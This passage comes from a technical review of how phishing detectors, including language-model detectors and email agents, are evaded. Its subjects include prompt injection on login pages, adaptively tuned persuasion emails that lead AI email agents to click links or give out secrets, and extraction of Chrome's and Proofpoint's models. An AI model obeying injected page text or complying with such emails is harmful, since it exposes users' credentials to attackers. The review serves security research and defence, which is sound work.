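The sample of 2,000 is also weaker evidence than 2,000 independent cases would be, because it consists of 200 combinations of message and position, each repeated on ten similar login pages, and the choice of brand made little difference.

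With the minimal prompt, changing only the address also succeeded against Grok on 33.5% of 200 pages, Llama on 22% and GPT-5 on 20%, but never against Gemma.

Koide and colleagues also ran a smaller test of two tasks that detectors such as KnowPhish and PhishAgent give to language models. Across 40 pages, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 20% of the time when the model had to recognise pages that ask for login details, and 12.5% of the time when it had to name the brand. The results cast doubt on the earlier reports of robustness but do not refute them, because the test used newer models and did not run the original detectors in full.

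### How much the defence helps

InjectDefuser marks the page's contents as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions in them. It can also look up the brand's genuine domains, and it checks the format of the model's answer. With GPT-5, only 5 of the 2,000 attacks on imitation pages succeeded against this defense. On real pages, 20 of 225 succeeded, a rate about 35 times as high. The real-page test used only some of the attack classes and positions, so the difference may be due as much to the mix of attacks as to the pages.

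InjectDefuser didn't help in every case. When the attack was only in the address, it succeeded against Grok on 8% of pages with the defence and 2% with the detailed prompt alone.

Koide and colleagues also ran the detectors on 250 legitimate sites from the bottom of a list of the million most popular. With the defence, GPT-5 flagged 1.2% of them. Gemma flagged 25.2%, up from 6.5% with the minimal prompt, so some of its apparent resistance to injection may be a general tendency to call pages phishing. GPT-5's rate, though much lower, would still be too high for a browser. It took an average of 14.65 seconds per site, which is too slow to check a page before someone starts typing a password.

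The attacks were simple and were not adapted to get around InjectDefuser, so a phisher who knew about the defence might do better. Koide and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the added text. When they searched real phishing sites, they found no clear examples of injections aimed at these detectors.

### Email agents under adaptive attack

An email agent is a language-model assistant that reads messages and acts on them. Like a detector, it has to recognise phishing, but its mistakes can be more serious because it may itself give the attacker information. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested such agents with emails that relied on persuasion and contained no prompt injection. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, and no emails left the laboratory.

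One language model wrote the emails from a set of instructions. Another revised those instructions according to how the target agent responded, and also rejected revisions that produced unrealistic emails. The system kept a revision only if it raised this score:

*J* = 0.5(1 − *D*) + 0.3*C* + 0.2(1 − *F*₁)

Here *D* is the share of phishing emails that the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from, and *C* is the share for which it did something unsafe, such as clicking a link or giving out a secret. *F*₁ combines *D* with precision, the share of emails handled in those four ways that were phishing.

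All six agents caught every phishing email drawn from public collections, most of which date from the 2000s. After the attack adapted to each agent, Qwen3.7-Plus caught none of the phishing emails and complied with 83% of them. Its score rose from 0.12 with the original instructions to 0.95. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.20 each caught only 17% of the emails, and GPT-5.4 caught 45%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still caught them all. A tester who used only the public emails would have rated all six agents equally safe.

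Tan and colleagues also wrote general instructions based on what had worked and tested them on nine other agents. Five caught at least 91% of the resulting phishing emails. The other four caught less than 10% and complied with 45% to 91%.

Archiving an email counts as detecting it, so high detection rates here call for some caution. The stricter measure of false alarms counts only legitimate emails that an agent reported. Across seven batches, GPT-5.6 caught every phishing email but also reported 20 of 58 legitimate ones, which would quickly become a nuisance in an office.

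### The same model with different instructions

If a phisher uses the same commercial model as a detector's maker, the surrogate and the target share their architecture and training data. This is case C1 in the DUMB scheme, the best case for an attacker without white-box access. But the scheme was designed for models that do one fixed task, and a language model's task depends on its system prompt, the instructions that users don't normally see.

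Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, missed from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending on its instructions. Averaged over all models, instructions that prioritized security led to 7% misses and 57% false positives, while instructions that prioritized efficiency led to 55% misses and 26% false positives.

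Instructions also change which evidence a model relies on. One set of instructions was to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link, and this worked well on most of the phishing emails. But 73 of them used the same domain for both, and GPT-4o mini caught only 22 of those. With instructions that also allowed it to act on other warning signs, it caught 56 and missed 17. So at most 17 of the 51 emails that got past the first version also got past the second, although the underlying model was the same.

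Litvak generated the emails with a language model, and the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate ones, which is probably more often than in real mail. When he tried the domain-matching instructions on 100 legitimate emails whose two domains differed, GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of them. The false positive rates may therefore be far higher in ordinary inboxes, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions on the 73 phishing emails.

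Prompt injection shows a similar gap. About 798 of Koide and colleagues' 2,000 attacks worked on GPT-5 with the minimal prompt, and at most 5 of those could also have worked with the defence. A phisher who practised on the undefended version would have greatly overestimated how well the attacks worked against the defended one. But the detailed prompt made Grok more vulnerable on the imitation pages, so someone who practised with the minimal prompt would have underestimated the attack.

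Tools and filters make the target even harder to copy. A detector may look up a domain's age or the addresses a brand really uses. Cloud providers add content filters, which Koide and colleagues left at their default settings, but another customer might change them. In Chrome's case, an outsider can rent a Gemini model but doesn't have the instructions Google gives it.

### A direct test of transfer between language models

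Tan and colleagues came closest to testing transfer directly. They used the email-writing instructions developed against each of their six agents on all six. The figures below are the share of phishing emails each agent missed. Bold figures are for the agent the attack was developed against.

| Attack developed against | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
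|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | **83%** | 0% | 8% | 42% | 17% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | **0%** | 0% | 17% | 25% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 0% | **0%** | 36% | 25% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67% | 0% | 25% | **83%** | 9% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 0% | 18% | 50% | **55%** | 67% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50% | 0% | 36% | 42% | 50% | **100%** |

On average, agents missed 54% of the emails from attacks developed against them and 29% of those from attacks developed against another agent. These aren't transfer rates in the strict sense, because there were no original emails that the target had first caught. Also, a way of writing emails carried over between agents, rather than any particular email.

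The attack developed against Gemini 3.5 Flash got no emails past it, but the one developed against Qwen got 4 of 11 through. Failing to break a model directly is therefore weak evidence that it's robust, even when the tester can query it freely. With so few emails, the 36% success rate is very uncertain (95% Wilson interval 15% to 65%).

Surrogates from the same company as the target weren't obviously better. No emails from the attack developed against GPT-5.4 evaded GPT-5.6, and none from the attack developed against Grok 4.20 evaded Grok 4.6. GPT-5 mini missed 58% of the emails from the GPT-5.4 attack but 83% of those from the Qwen attack. This differs from the deepfake detectors, where shared pretraining clearly helped attackers. The effect of persuasive wording may depend less on the details of a model's weights than the effect of tiny pixel changes does, although a moderate advantage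 from using the same company's models could easily go undetected in batches of 11 or 12 phishing emails.

All the agents in this experiment had the same instructions, while Litvak varied the instructions but did not develop attacks against any version. To fill this gap, researchers would need to develop an attack on a commercial model with one system prompt, then test it on the same model with other prompts that the attacker can't see. They would need to start with phishing pages that the model detects under every prompt, and to run the unaltered pages repeatedly, since a language model can give different answers to the same page.

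## Tests of models extracted from the Chrome browser

Nobody outside Google can see the instructions it gives Gemini, but Chrome has also long run smaller phishing models on users' computers. Anyone who installs the browser gets a copy of these models and can test pages on them as often as they like without querying Google. An outsider can therefore gain white-box access to this part of the system. Two studies from Renmin University of China, published in 2016 and 2023, did so with successive versions of Chrome.

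### Why the models are within reach

Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender and used to work on Chrome, writes in *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (text/plain, 2024) that an attacker can defeat local detection by downloading the browser and adjusting a page until it no longer triggers a warning. But checking pages on a server requires a fleet of secured virtual machines, and phishers can use cloaking against them.

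Privacy is another reason to keep the models local. According to Chromium Blog's *Faster and more efficient phishing detection in M92* (2021), Chrome by default never sends images of pages out of the browser, so the user's computer has to analyse them. The models therefore have to use little computing power. An update that year cut the average wait for a result from 1.8 seconds to 100 milliseconds, which matters because a warning does little good after someone has typed a password.

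Lawrence describes a local check in which the browser warns users when they type a known password into the wrong site. This check is much harder to evade by changing the page, because a phishing page exists to collect passwords. But the first victim's password may already have been stolen when the warning appears.

### The scoring rules of 2016

The older of Chrome's two local models scores a page's address, HTML and text. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted it from Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. They found a logistic regression with 2,130 scoring rules:

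*L* = *w*₁ + Σ *w*ᵢ × (product of the feature values in rule *i*), summed over rules 2 to 2,130

score = *e*^*L* ÷ (1 + *e*^*L*)

Each rule has a weight *w* and, apart from the first, between one and four features. Most features equal 1 if the page has them and 0 if it doesn't, so a rule usually counts only when all its features are present. Chrome treated a page as phishing if the score was at least 0.5, or equivalently if *L* was at least 0.

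Google tried to hide the features by storing them as hashes, codes that are easy to compute from a phrase but impractical to reverse. But anyone can hash a large number of likely phrases and look for matches. Liang and colleagues identified 815 of the 1,009 features this way or directly from the code. They recovered every feature of 1,807 rules (84.8%), some of the features of another 196, and none of the features of the remaining 127.

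They then altered 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank in two ways, either adding features that lowered the score or removing ones that raised it. Chrome 45, the latest version at the time, missed all 100 pages with either method. Six additions to an imitation of Chase bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, so *L* fell from about 6.6 to −1.0. Because *L* is a simple sum, an attacker who knows the rules can calculate a change's effect before making it. Later attacks on the same filter needed less inside knowledge.

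Liang and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 pages Chrome caught before the changes. Every page needed at least one addition, which suggests that all of them started above the threshold. If so, either the researchers selected pages that Chrome caught, or the model was much better in 2015 than later measurements suggest.

The researchers recommended deep learning to make extraction less useful, reasoning that nobody could work out how a large neural network's inputs relate to its output. Google later added a neural network, and members of the same group evaded it too.

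### The image classifier

Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, studied the newer model, which classifies a page by its appearance. Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and feeds it to the network. The network has 19 outputs, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. Each of the 18 has its own threshold, and Chrome marks the page as suspicious if any of them exceeds it. The labels are hashed, but Miao and colleagues infer from the model's behaviour that they stand for commonly imitated sites such as Microsoft, Facebook and Netflix.

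The network's complexity gave little protection because an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient without understanding them. This is the white-box case, in which the cosine is 1.

Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image model caught, 50 from PhishTank and 85 from a similar service, OpenPhish. After they made small changes to each page's appearance, the model missed all 135. They tested the changes on working pages in the browser, so the result doesn't depend on images that no real page could produce. Each altered image took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare without a graphics processor.

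The conditional success rate was 100%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 97% to 100%. The interval is somewhat too narrow because 74 of the pages imitated Microsoft and many of them may have looked alike. Even so, the model was almost certainly easy to evade for someone who had a copy.

Miao and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes. They showed 23 computer science students a mixture of altered and original phishing pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal.

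| Pages shown | Responses | Students marked something abnormal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 842 | 286, counting only marks in the right place | 34.0% |
| Original | 858 | 284, counting marks anywhere | 33.1% |

The nearly equal shares suggest that students could hardly tell the pages apart. However, the comparison is uneven because a student who sensed something wrong with an altered page but marked the wrong spot was counted as having missed the change. The students may therefore have been better at spotting altered pages than the table suggests. But they knew they were looking for flaws, unlike ordinary visitors. The study didn't measure whether anyone would have entered a password, although the changes were so slight that most people who trusted the original would probably trust the altered version too.

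### Two quick repairs

Filtering out visual noise before classification let the model catch 92 of the 135 altered pages again (68.1%). In a second test, Miao and colleagues retrained the model on 50 of the altered pages, and it then caught all 85 others.

Neither result shows that Google could have used the repairs unchanged. Miao and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the repaired models and didn't adapt their attack to either repair. An attacker could extract the retrained model and repeat the attack, so Google would have to retrain regularly.

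### Defeating a component and defeating the product

Miao and colleagues conclude that sophisticated phishing pages can completely evade Google's classifier and that billions of Chrome users are exposed. Their experiment supports the first claim if "classifier" means the models in the browser. It provides much less evidence about how many people would reach a phishing page without a warning.

Pourmohamad and colleagues hosted the altered pages on a local server to keep them from leaking. Chrome doesn't classify pages at local addresses, so they removed that exemption from Chromium's code. Using Chromium instead of Chrome probably didn't affect the results, since 100 phishing pages opened in both browsers received identical classifications. The local server matters more, because crawlers couldn't visit the pages and nobody could report them, so they couldn't end up on a blocklist. On the public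 internet, a page that evaded the local models could still be blocklisted after a crawl or a report, though this might happen within an hour or not at all.

The experiment also left out a check on Google's servers. Pourmohamad and colleagues describe Chrome as showing a warning whenever a local score passes its threshold, but this appears to be wrong. Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025), in *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, put the question to Chromium's developers. One of them, Daniel Rubery, replied that neither local model can trigger a warning on its own. When a score passes its threshold, Chrome sends data about the page to Safe Browsing, and a warning appears only if a larger model there agrees. For this route,

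chance of a warning = chance that a local model flags the page × chance that the server then confirms it

If an attack reduces the first factor to zero, the server check can't catch the page, because Chrome never queries the server about it. Leaving out that check therefore doesn't weaken the result for the altered pages, but it does affect the comparison with the originals. The local model flagged all 135 originals, but Google's servers might not have confirmed every one. If ordinary Chrome would have shown no warning for some of them, altering those pages gave the phisher no advantage on this route.

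Rubery says the server check is meant to make warnings more precise. It may also protect innocent sites. text/plain notes that an attacker could get someone else's site blocked by sending Google or Microsoft faked reports from a browser, so a browser maker can't simply trust what a local model reports.

Evading a local model can also harm people other than the first visitor. Chrome's reports help fill the blocklist, so a page that never triggers a report may stay off it for longer.

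### A model that already misses most phishing pages

Pourmohamad and colleagues tested successive versions of Chrome's content model on phishing pages from PhishTank between 2019 and 2023 and reported a headline detection rate of 14%.

It isn't clear which test the 14% detection rate comes from. The paper gives it as the rate in May 2020 among the pages that reached the classifier, about 198 of 300, which would mean the model detected about 28 pages, or 9% of all 300. But the paper's chart of six smaller tests, each with 100 new pages, shows that the model missed 96% in May 2020, and the paper also gives 14% as the result for the last version. For a single test of 100 pages, the 95% Wilson interval around 14% is 9% to 22%. The exact rate is uncertain, but by all these figures the model missed most of the phishing pages it examined.

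*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* allows a rough check. Only 20 of its 135 phishing pages needed further changes to get past the content model, which implies that this model would have caught about 15% of them. The image model had caught all 135, so they were not a random sample and the close match may be partly luck.

The number of additional pages that an attack gets past a detector depends on two rates:

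extra share missed = detection rate before the attack × conditional success rate

The model detects 14% of phishing pages, so an attack that always works gets an extra 140 of every 1,000 past it. The other 860 would have got through unaltered. Against a detector that catches 90%, an attack that works only 30% of the time gets an extra 270 through. The second attack looks much less impressive in a paper, even though it lets through nearly twice as many extra pages.

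A low starting detection rate also gives phishers less reason to attack the content model, since most of them could get past it without changing their pages. Some could also avoid it without lowering their page's score, because Chrome abandons the check if extracting the features takes too long. Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can exploit this without knowing the model's weights.

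We can't do the same calculation for the image model. Pourmohamad and colleagues published no separate detection rate for it, and Miao and colleagues don't say how many pages they tried in order to find 135 that it caught. The attack would matter much less if they had to try thousands than if they needed only 150. In 2025, Hoang Nguyen Dai tested copies of the Bank of America, Chase and Wells Fargo sites and found that none of the image scores passed its threshold, although the content model worked as expected. Perhaps none of the 18 phishing outputs covers those banks. Rubery didn't know what the categories represented.

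He also said that Google designs the local models for high recall, meaning that they should catch most phishing pages and leave the server to filter out false alarms. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with that aim. Because the server checks again, a browser maker has less reason to accept missed phishing pages in order to avoid false warnings. The models may have improved since 2023, and Pourmohamad and colleagues found some progress over the years they studied.

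### What an outsider can extract now

Both Renmin studies describe old versions of Chrome, so their success rates are out of date. But Rubery's replies show that Chrome still used both local models in September 2025, and Chromium's source code includes test files for the content model and for desktop and Android versions of the image model.

An extracted model goes out of date. The Chromium Projects' *Safe Browsing*, a design document from around 2016, explains that Chrome downloads an updated phishing model when it starts and periodically afterwards. A page tuned to the old weights may fail against the new ones, although the attacker can download the update too. Google may also have made extraction harder. In the 2025 discussion, another developer reported that Google's servers had refused to supply models to a Chromium build. But Chrome still needs the models on the user's computer to run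 them there.

Until Google moved its language-model check to the server in October 2026, an attacker could also have practised prompt injection privately on the browser's copy of Gemini Nano. Bawa and colleagues wrote when the check launched that Google was studying such exploits. Someone who tests a page on the older local models can find out whether it would make Chrome consult Safe Browsing, but not what Safe Browsing would decide.

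## Tests of whether attacks carry over to commercial products

An attacker can also practise on Chrome's local models in private, then try the altered pages on another company's detector whose workings are hidden. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this approach against TrafficLight, a browser extension from the security company Bitdefender. The extension does part of its analysis on Bitdefender's servers, and the company has published nothing about how it works.

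### From Google's filter to TrafficLight

Lei and colleagues ran 3,000 phishing pages from PhishTank through the scoring model in Chromium 72, a later version of the one that Liang and colleagues had extracted. It caught 305 of them, about 10%, which fits the low detection rates that Pourmohamad and colleagues found. The team then altered each of the 305 pages in three ways until Google's model no longer flagged it:

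- The white-box attack used the model's rules and weights to pick the edits that would lower the score fastest.
- The grey-box attack used the rules but not the weights, so it had to try edits and check the score.
- The black-box attack used neither. It rewrote parts of the page's code, watched the score, and added invisible material from legitimate sites if the rewriting wasn't enough.

These names describe what the attacker knew about Google's model. The attacker knew nothing about TrafficLight in any case, so all three were transfer attacks on that product. Even the black-box attack relied on exact scores from Google's model, which the researchers obtained by modifying Chromium to print them.

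Each attack got all 305 pages past Google's model. Screenshots of the altered pages matched the originals pixel for pixel. Few laboratory studies have such good evidence that their altered pages would still deceive people, although screenshots can't show that the pages' forms still work.

TrafficLight was harder to test because it caught only 32 of the 305 seed pages in their original form. Lei and colleagues used the altered versions of those 32, three per seed, so the results are transfer rates in the strict sense.

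| Knowledge of Google's model | Google's features changed per page, on average | Missed by TrafficLight | Transfer rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | About 1.3 | 0 of 32 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| Grey box | About 6 | 16 of 32 | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| Black box | About 5 | 26 of 32 | 81% | 65% to 91% |

The averages in the second column cover all 305 seeds and leave out the extra material that seven pages needed in the black-box attack. For the black-box result, *p* is 0.8125 and *n* is 32, so the Wilson formula gives (0.8725 ± 0.1480) ÷ 1.1201, or 64.7% to 91.1%. For the white-box result, *p* is 0, so the formula gives (0.0600 ± 0.0600) ÷ 1.1201, or 0% to 10.7%.

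The paper's abstract gives the transfer rate as "up to 81.25%", the highest of the three results. Overall, TrafficLight missed 42 of the 96 altered pages (44%).

Chance can't explain the gap between the black-box and white-box attacks. Both started from the same 32 seeds, and in all 26 cases where the verdicts differed, only the black-box version got through. If the two attacks were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about once in 33 million tries. The gap between the black-box and grey-box attacks is less certain because the published totals don't show which pages got through with each attack. If every page that got through with the grey-box attack also got through with the black-box attack, the verdicts differed on ten pages, all in favour of the black-box attack, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If the two sets of successful pages overlapped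 as little as possible, the split was 16 to 6 in favour of the black-box attack, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time.

All these calculations assume the pages are independent, which is doubtful. Of the seven pages hardest to get past Google's model, three imitated the same cPanel login page and three imitated the same Alibaba login page. If the 32 seeds also include near-copies, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

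The 81% also comes from an unusual group of pages. An attack built on Google's model has to start from a page that this model flags, so every seed had to be flagged by both Google's model and TrafficLight, and only 32 of the original 3,000 were. Pages that both detectors flag probably have the features that most detectors look for, and removing those features may work better on them than on pages that TrafficLight flags because of other features.

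TrafficLight's low initial detection rate also limits the practical effect of the attack. It missed 273 of the 305 pages before anyone altered them, and the black-box attack would have raised that number to 299, assuming TrafficLight still missed the original 273.

Low starting rates are still common. *ReDence* (2026) presents a research detector for online scams and compares it with four commercial protections. When its developers first checked the scam sites it had found, SmartScreen blocked 15.2% of them, Malwarebytes Browser Guard 16.0%, Google Safe Browsing 16.3% and Norton Safe Web 20.1%. These rates aren't for phishing alone, since many of the sites were scams that don't ask for passwords, but they suggest that a tester in 2026 could face the same shortage of usable seeds.

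### Why the smallest edits transferred worst

The white-box attacker knew the most about Google's model but did worst against TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attack made minor edits aimed at particular rules in Google's model, while the black-box attack made more edits, which also depended less on that model. There is no reason to expect an edit that exploits one model's peculiar weights to affect another detector, but rewriting a login form so that software has trouble recognising it could affect any detector that looks for login forms.

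The explanation is plausible, but it combines two causes, the size of the changes and how specific they are to one model (a low cosine, in the gradient approximation). The white-box attack crossed Google's threshold as efficiently as it could and then stopped, so its changes were small. They may have failed against TrafficLight because they were in the wrong direction, or because they were in roughly the right direction but too small. A tester could separate the two causes by continuing the white-box attack past Google's threshold until it had altered each page as much as the black-box attack did.

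The number of edits can't fully explain how well an attack carries over, though. The grey-box attack changed slightly more of Google's features than the black-box attack and added thousands of invisible elements to some pages, yet fewer of its pages got past TrafficLight. This supports the view that the kind of edit matters, although a count of Google's features leaves out any changes that only TrafficLight would detect.

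Alternatively, TrafficLight may have recognised the seed pages from a collection of known phishing pages. A page with one or two small edits would still match, but a more heavily edited page might not. Any sufficiently large edits would then have worked, making Google's model irrelevant as a surrogate. The evidence is somewhat against the simplest version of this explanation, in which TrafficLight compared the overall structure of pages. Lei and colleagues found that most white-box and black-box pages were over 90% similar in structure to their originals, while the grey-box pages had often changed more, so the grey-box pages should have been the most successful. TrafficLight could still have matched something narrower, such as particular pieces of text or code. Pages with random edits of the same size would have tested this, but the study didn't include any.

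Lei and colleagues suggest that TrafficLight may use features similar to Google's, but say they can't determine why the attacks worked. Shared features would help explain the black-box result. But if the two detectors also gave those features similar weights, we would expect at least a few of the white-box pages to evade TrafficLight, unless its margins were much larger.

The white-box pages serve as a control, because they were nearly identical to the seeds and TrafficLight caught all 32. The study doesn't say at what addresses or on what dates the researchers opened the pages. If they opened all the altered pages in the same way, though, few of the 26 misses can be due to unreliable verdicts or to TrafficLight having recognised the seeds only by their original addresses.

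A tester who ran only the white-box attack might have called TrafficLight robust. Mamede and colleagues warn against this mistake in their work on deepfake detectors.

Lei and colleagues also propose a defence called Pelican, which compares a page's structure with that of recently caught phishing pages. It recognised all 915 altered pages (305 for each attack). However, they compared each altered page only with its own original and did not report how often Pelican would flag legitimate pages. A copy of a bank's login page has much the same structure as the genuine page, so Pelican has to check a list of trusted sites first. Pelican also works only if the detector caught the original page, and TrafficLight had missed 90% of the originals.

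### A copy of Proofpoint's spam score

Google's model was a convenient surrogate because it was already on every user's computer. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, made their own surrogate by copying part of a commercial mail filter, Proofpoint Email Protection. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, technical information that most people never look at. Pearce and Landers collected emails with their scores and trained a copy on them. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which unofficially reposts a case record written by the research organisation MITRE, the copy was a neural network that predicted the score from the words in an email. The researchers looked for words that raised or lowered the copy's score and used what they learned to write emails that scored well on the real system.

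MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers versions of the product up to September 8, 2019. It says that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", but it doesn't say that any were delivered. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), from a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the researchers did bypass the live system and that their emails went undetected. It doesn't give the number of emails sent or delivered, so we can't calculate a transfer rate.

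The vendor disputed how much the copy would help an attacker. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) makes several separate points:

- The researchers copied an interim score from an engine called MLX, and the product does not use that score directly to block spam.
- MLX detects only spam and plays no part in blocking viruses or malware.
- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes.
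- The vast majority of customers also use a second engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service. It updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so Proofpoint says that copying scores in bulk does not work against it.
- The method relies on a customer's own mail servers bouncing messages sent to people who don't exist, since the bounced messages can carry the scores back to the sender. A recommended setting, Recipient Verification, prevents this.
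- Targeted Attack Protection, a separate Proofpoint product, and the company's other products are unaffected.

Proofpoint accepted that the weakness affected every version of Email Protection but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10 on the standard scale. It recommended turning on Recipient Verification and offered the option of removing the scores from headers, which it said would not make the filter less effective.

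The point about the interim score is strong, because if the product combines this score with other evidence, an email could score well on MLX and still end up in the spam folder. The second engine matters too, because an attacker who tests emails on one account may learn little about how the filter will treat them in someone else's. Updates every five minutes, however, would defeat the copy only if they changed the scores it had learned to predict, and the association between certain words and spam may last for months. Proofpoint gives no delivery rates either, and neither side published the simple test of sending pairs of emails, one tuned on the copy and one not, to accounts protected by both engines and counting how many of each arrived.

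It is also unclear how much the case concerns phishing. In its reply, the vendor discusses spam, viruses and malware but not phishing. According to PromptRiskDB, the researchers chose this score partly because it was related to the product's phishing score, which suggests some connection. Even a very accurate copy of the filter might have been a poor guide to evading it, as Becker and colleagues found with their copies of hate-speech detectors.

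The filter has probably changed a lot since then. Proofpoint (2026) describes its current process in a model card, a summary of how a company trains and uses its AI. The company keeps its training methods secret, retrains its models with feedback from analysts, and runs each new model on live mail alongside the old one before replacing it. The new model has to outperform the old one on labelled examples, but Proofpoint doesn't mention in the card any tests with emails altered to evade detection. However, Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a system that students built for the company to test classifiers on emails reworded or otherwise altered to evade detection while remaining readable.

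### Google's test of its own malware scanner

Outsiders could not inspect TrafficLight or Proofpoint's filter to find out why an attack had worked. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues had a large advantage in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) because they worked at Google and tested Gmail with the Gmail team's permission. Their study concerns malicious attachments, not phishing, so its percentages don't measure how often phishing pages evade detection. It is still the best-controlled study of how keeping a deployed model secret affects transfer.

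Gmail sends each attachment to a scanner for its file type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs.

Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail used the same version. An attacker therefore had white-box access to this component, but the specialised scanners and Gmail's other checks remained hidden. Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing at most 13 bytes, without damaging the files.

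The researchers tried the whole attack chain with a single malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not detect it. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account they controlled. They also had to change the file's name to avoid a separate check, and the new name could make some recipients less able or willing to open it. The paper explains that Gmail would normally route such a file to the right scanner and catch it, but it doesn't report sending the unaltered PDF under the same changed name. One success in one attempt gives a Wilson interval of 21% to 100%, so the test shows little more than that the attack is possible. It also wasn't a transfer test in the usual sense, because the attacker's model and the target were the same.

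The transfer results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers asked what would happen if Google kept the deployed version of Magika secret. They trained substitute models on about 20 million files similar to Magika's training data and tested attacks on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognises.

| What Google keeps secret | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
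| Nothing | Attacks the exact model | About 90% success with 5 bytes changed |
| The weights, after retraining the same design | Uses one substitute | 35% success with 10 bytes changed |
| Which parts of a file the model reads | Combines up to 4,096 substitutes | Over 90% success |
| The key to a scrambling step | Combines 512 substitutes | 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

In the second row, the substitute and the target had the same design and similar training data, and differed mainly in the randomness of training. Even that difference reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to about one in three. An attacker with more computing power could largely overcome this protection by designing the attack to fool several substitutes at once. Such attacks transferred much better and, with enough substitutes, succeeded almost as often as attacks designed on the target itself.

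These experiments probably overstate what an attacker could do with working files. Nasr and colleagues built function-preserving versions of the attack for only seven file types, but the transfer experiments covered all 113. The figures in the first two rows therefore seem to include altered files that would no longer open. Feature-space attacks on phishing detectors have a similar problem.

The experiments also help explain the puzzling TrafficLight result. As the researchers added substitute models, the attacker needed to change fewer bytes to reach the same success rate against the target. Transfer improved because the changes no longer depended on one model's quirks. This makes Lei and colleagues' explanation more credible, although it doesn't show that the same thing happened in their experiment.

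### How Google repaired it

Nasr and colleagues tried several defences before finding one that worked well enough. Training the model on altered files made it resist small changes, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained it against changes of 10 bytes, and below 90% for 15 bytes. They also trained the public model to lower the cosine similarity between its gradients and the private model's. This worked against an attacker with one substitute model but not against one who trained many.

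The defence uses part of a standard encryption method to scramble a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Without the key, an attacker who knows the whole procedure still can't reproduce the target model's input. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and a light version has little effect on accuracy. Google added the defence to Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues say their original attacks no longer work there.

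The repair's designers don't present it as a complete solution. An attacker who obtained the key would regain white-box access, and one without it might still succeed by querying the deployed system many times. Attacks built on unrelated models might also transfer. Even random changes sometimes fooled the model when they altered enough bytes. The same team ran the published tests of the repair, and outsiders can't repeat them on the deployed model without the key.

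The same repair might not work for a phishing detector. Nasr and colleagues think it worked because different types of file have very different patterns that survive some scrambling, and they are unsure whether it would work for subtler tasks. A detector built on a pretrained language model would probably lose much of its ability if its maker scrambled the words. The maker could more easily keep other things secret, such as which parts of a page the detector reads, but judging by the third row of the table, a determined attacker could overcome this secrecy.

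### One phishing product and 32 pages

A limited search found no surrogate tests from 2025 or 2026 on commercial phishing detectors, but it may have missed some, especially for mail filters. The direct evidence with published counts therefore comes from one product, one surrogate and 32 seed pages, and it is at least six years old. The Proofpoint case adds a second product but no counts. Becker and colleagues attacked two live commercial services with larger samples, but those services detect hate speech.

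One reason for the shortage is that verdicts are hard to collect. Lei and colleagues also tried to run their transfer test on other anti-phishing tools, but could not collect those tools' verdicts automatically.

Recent research on commercial products has mostly addressed questions other than transfer. Chand, Nikiforakis and Vadrevu (2025) evaded the anti-phishing systems of major email providers by learning to recognise the providers' automated visits, a form of cloaking that needs no surrogate. *Artifact Security Email Phishing and BEC Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), a notice from AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for security testing, describes an independent test of mail protection from Barracuda, Check Point, Darktrace, Google and Microsoft. The test's stated aims are to measure how well the products stop phishing and limit the damage afterwards. Microsoft's own comparisons of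 mail security products use threats found in real mail rather than synthetic ones. This makes the results more realistic, but real phishing emails don't come with an unaltered original, so these comparisons can't measure a transfer rate.

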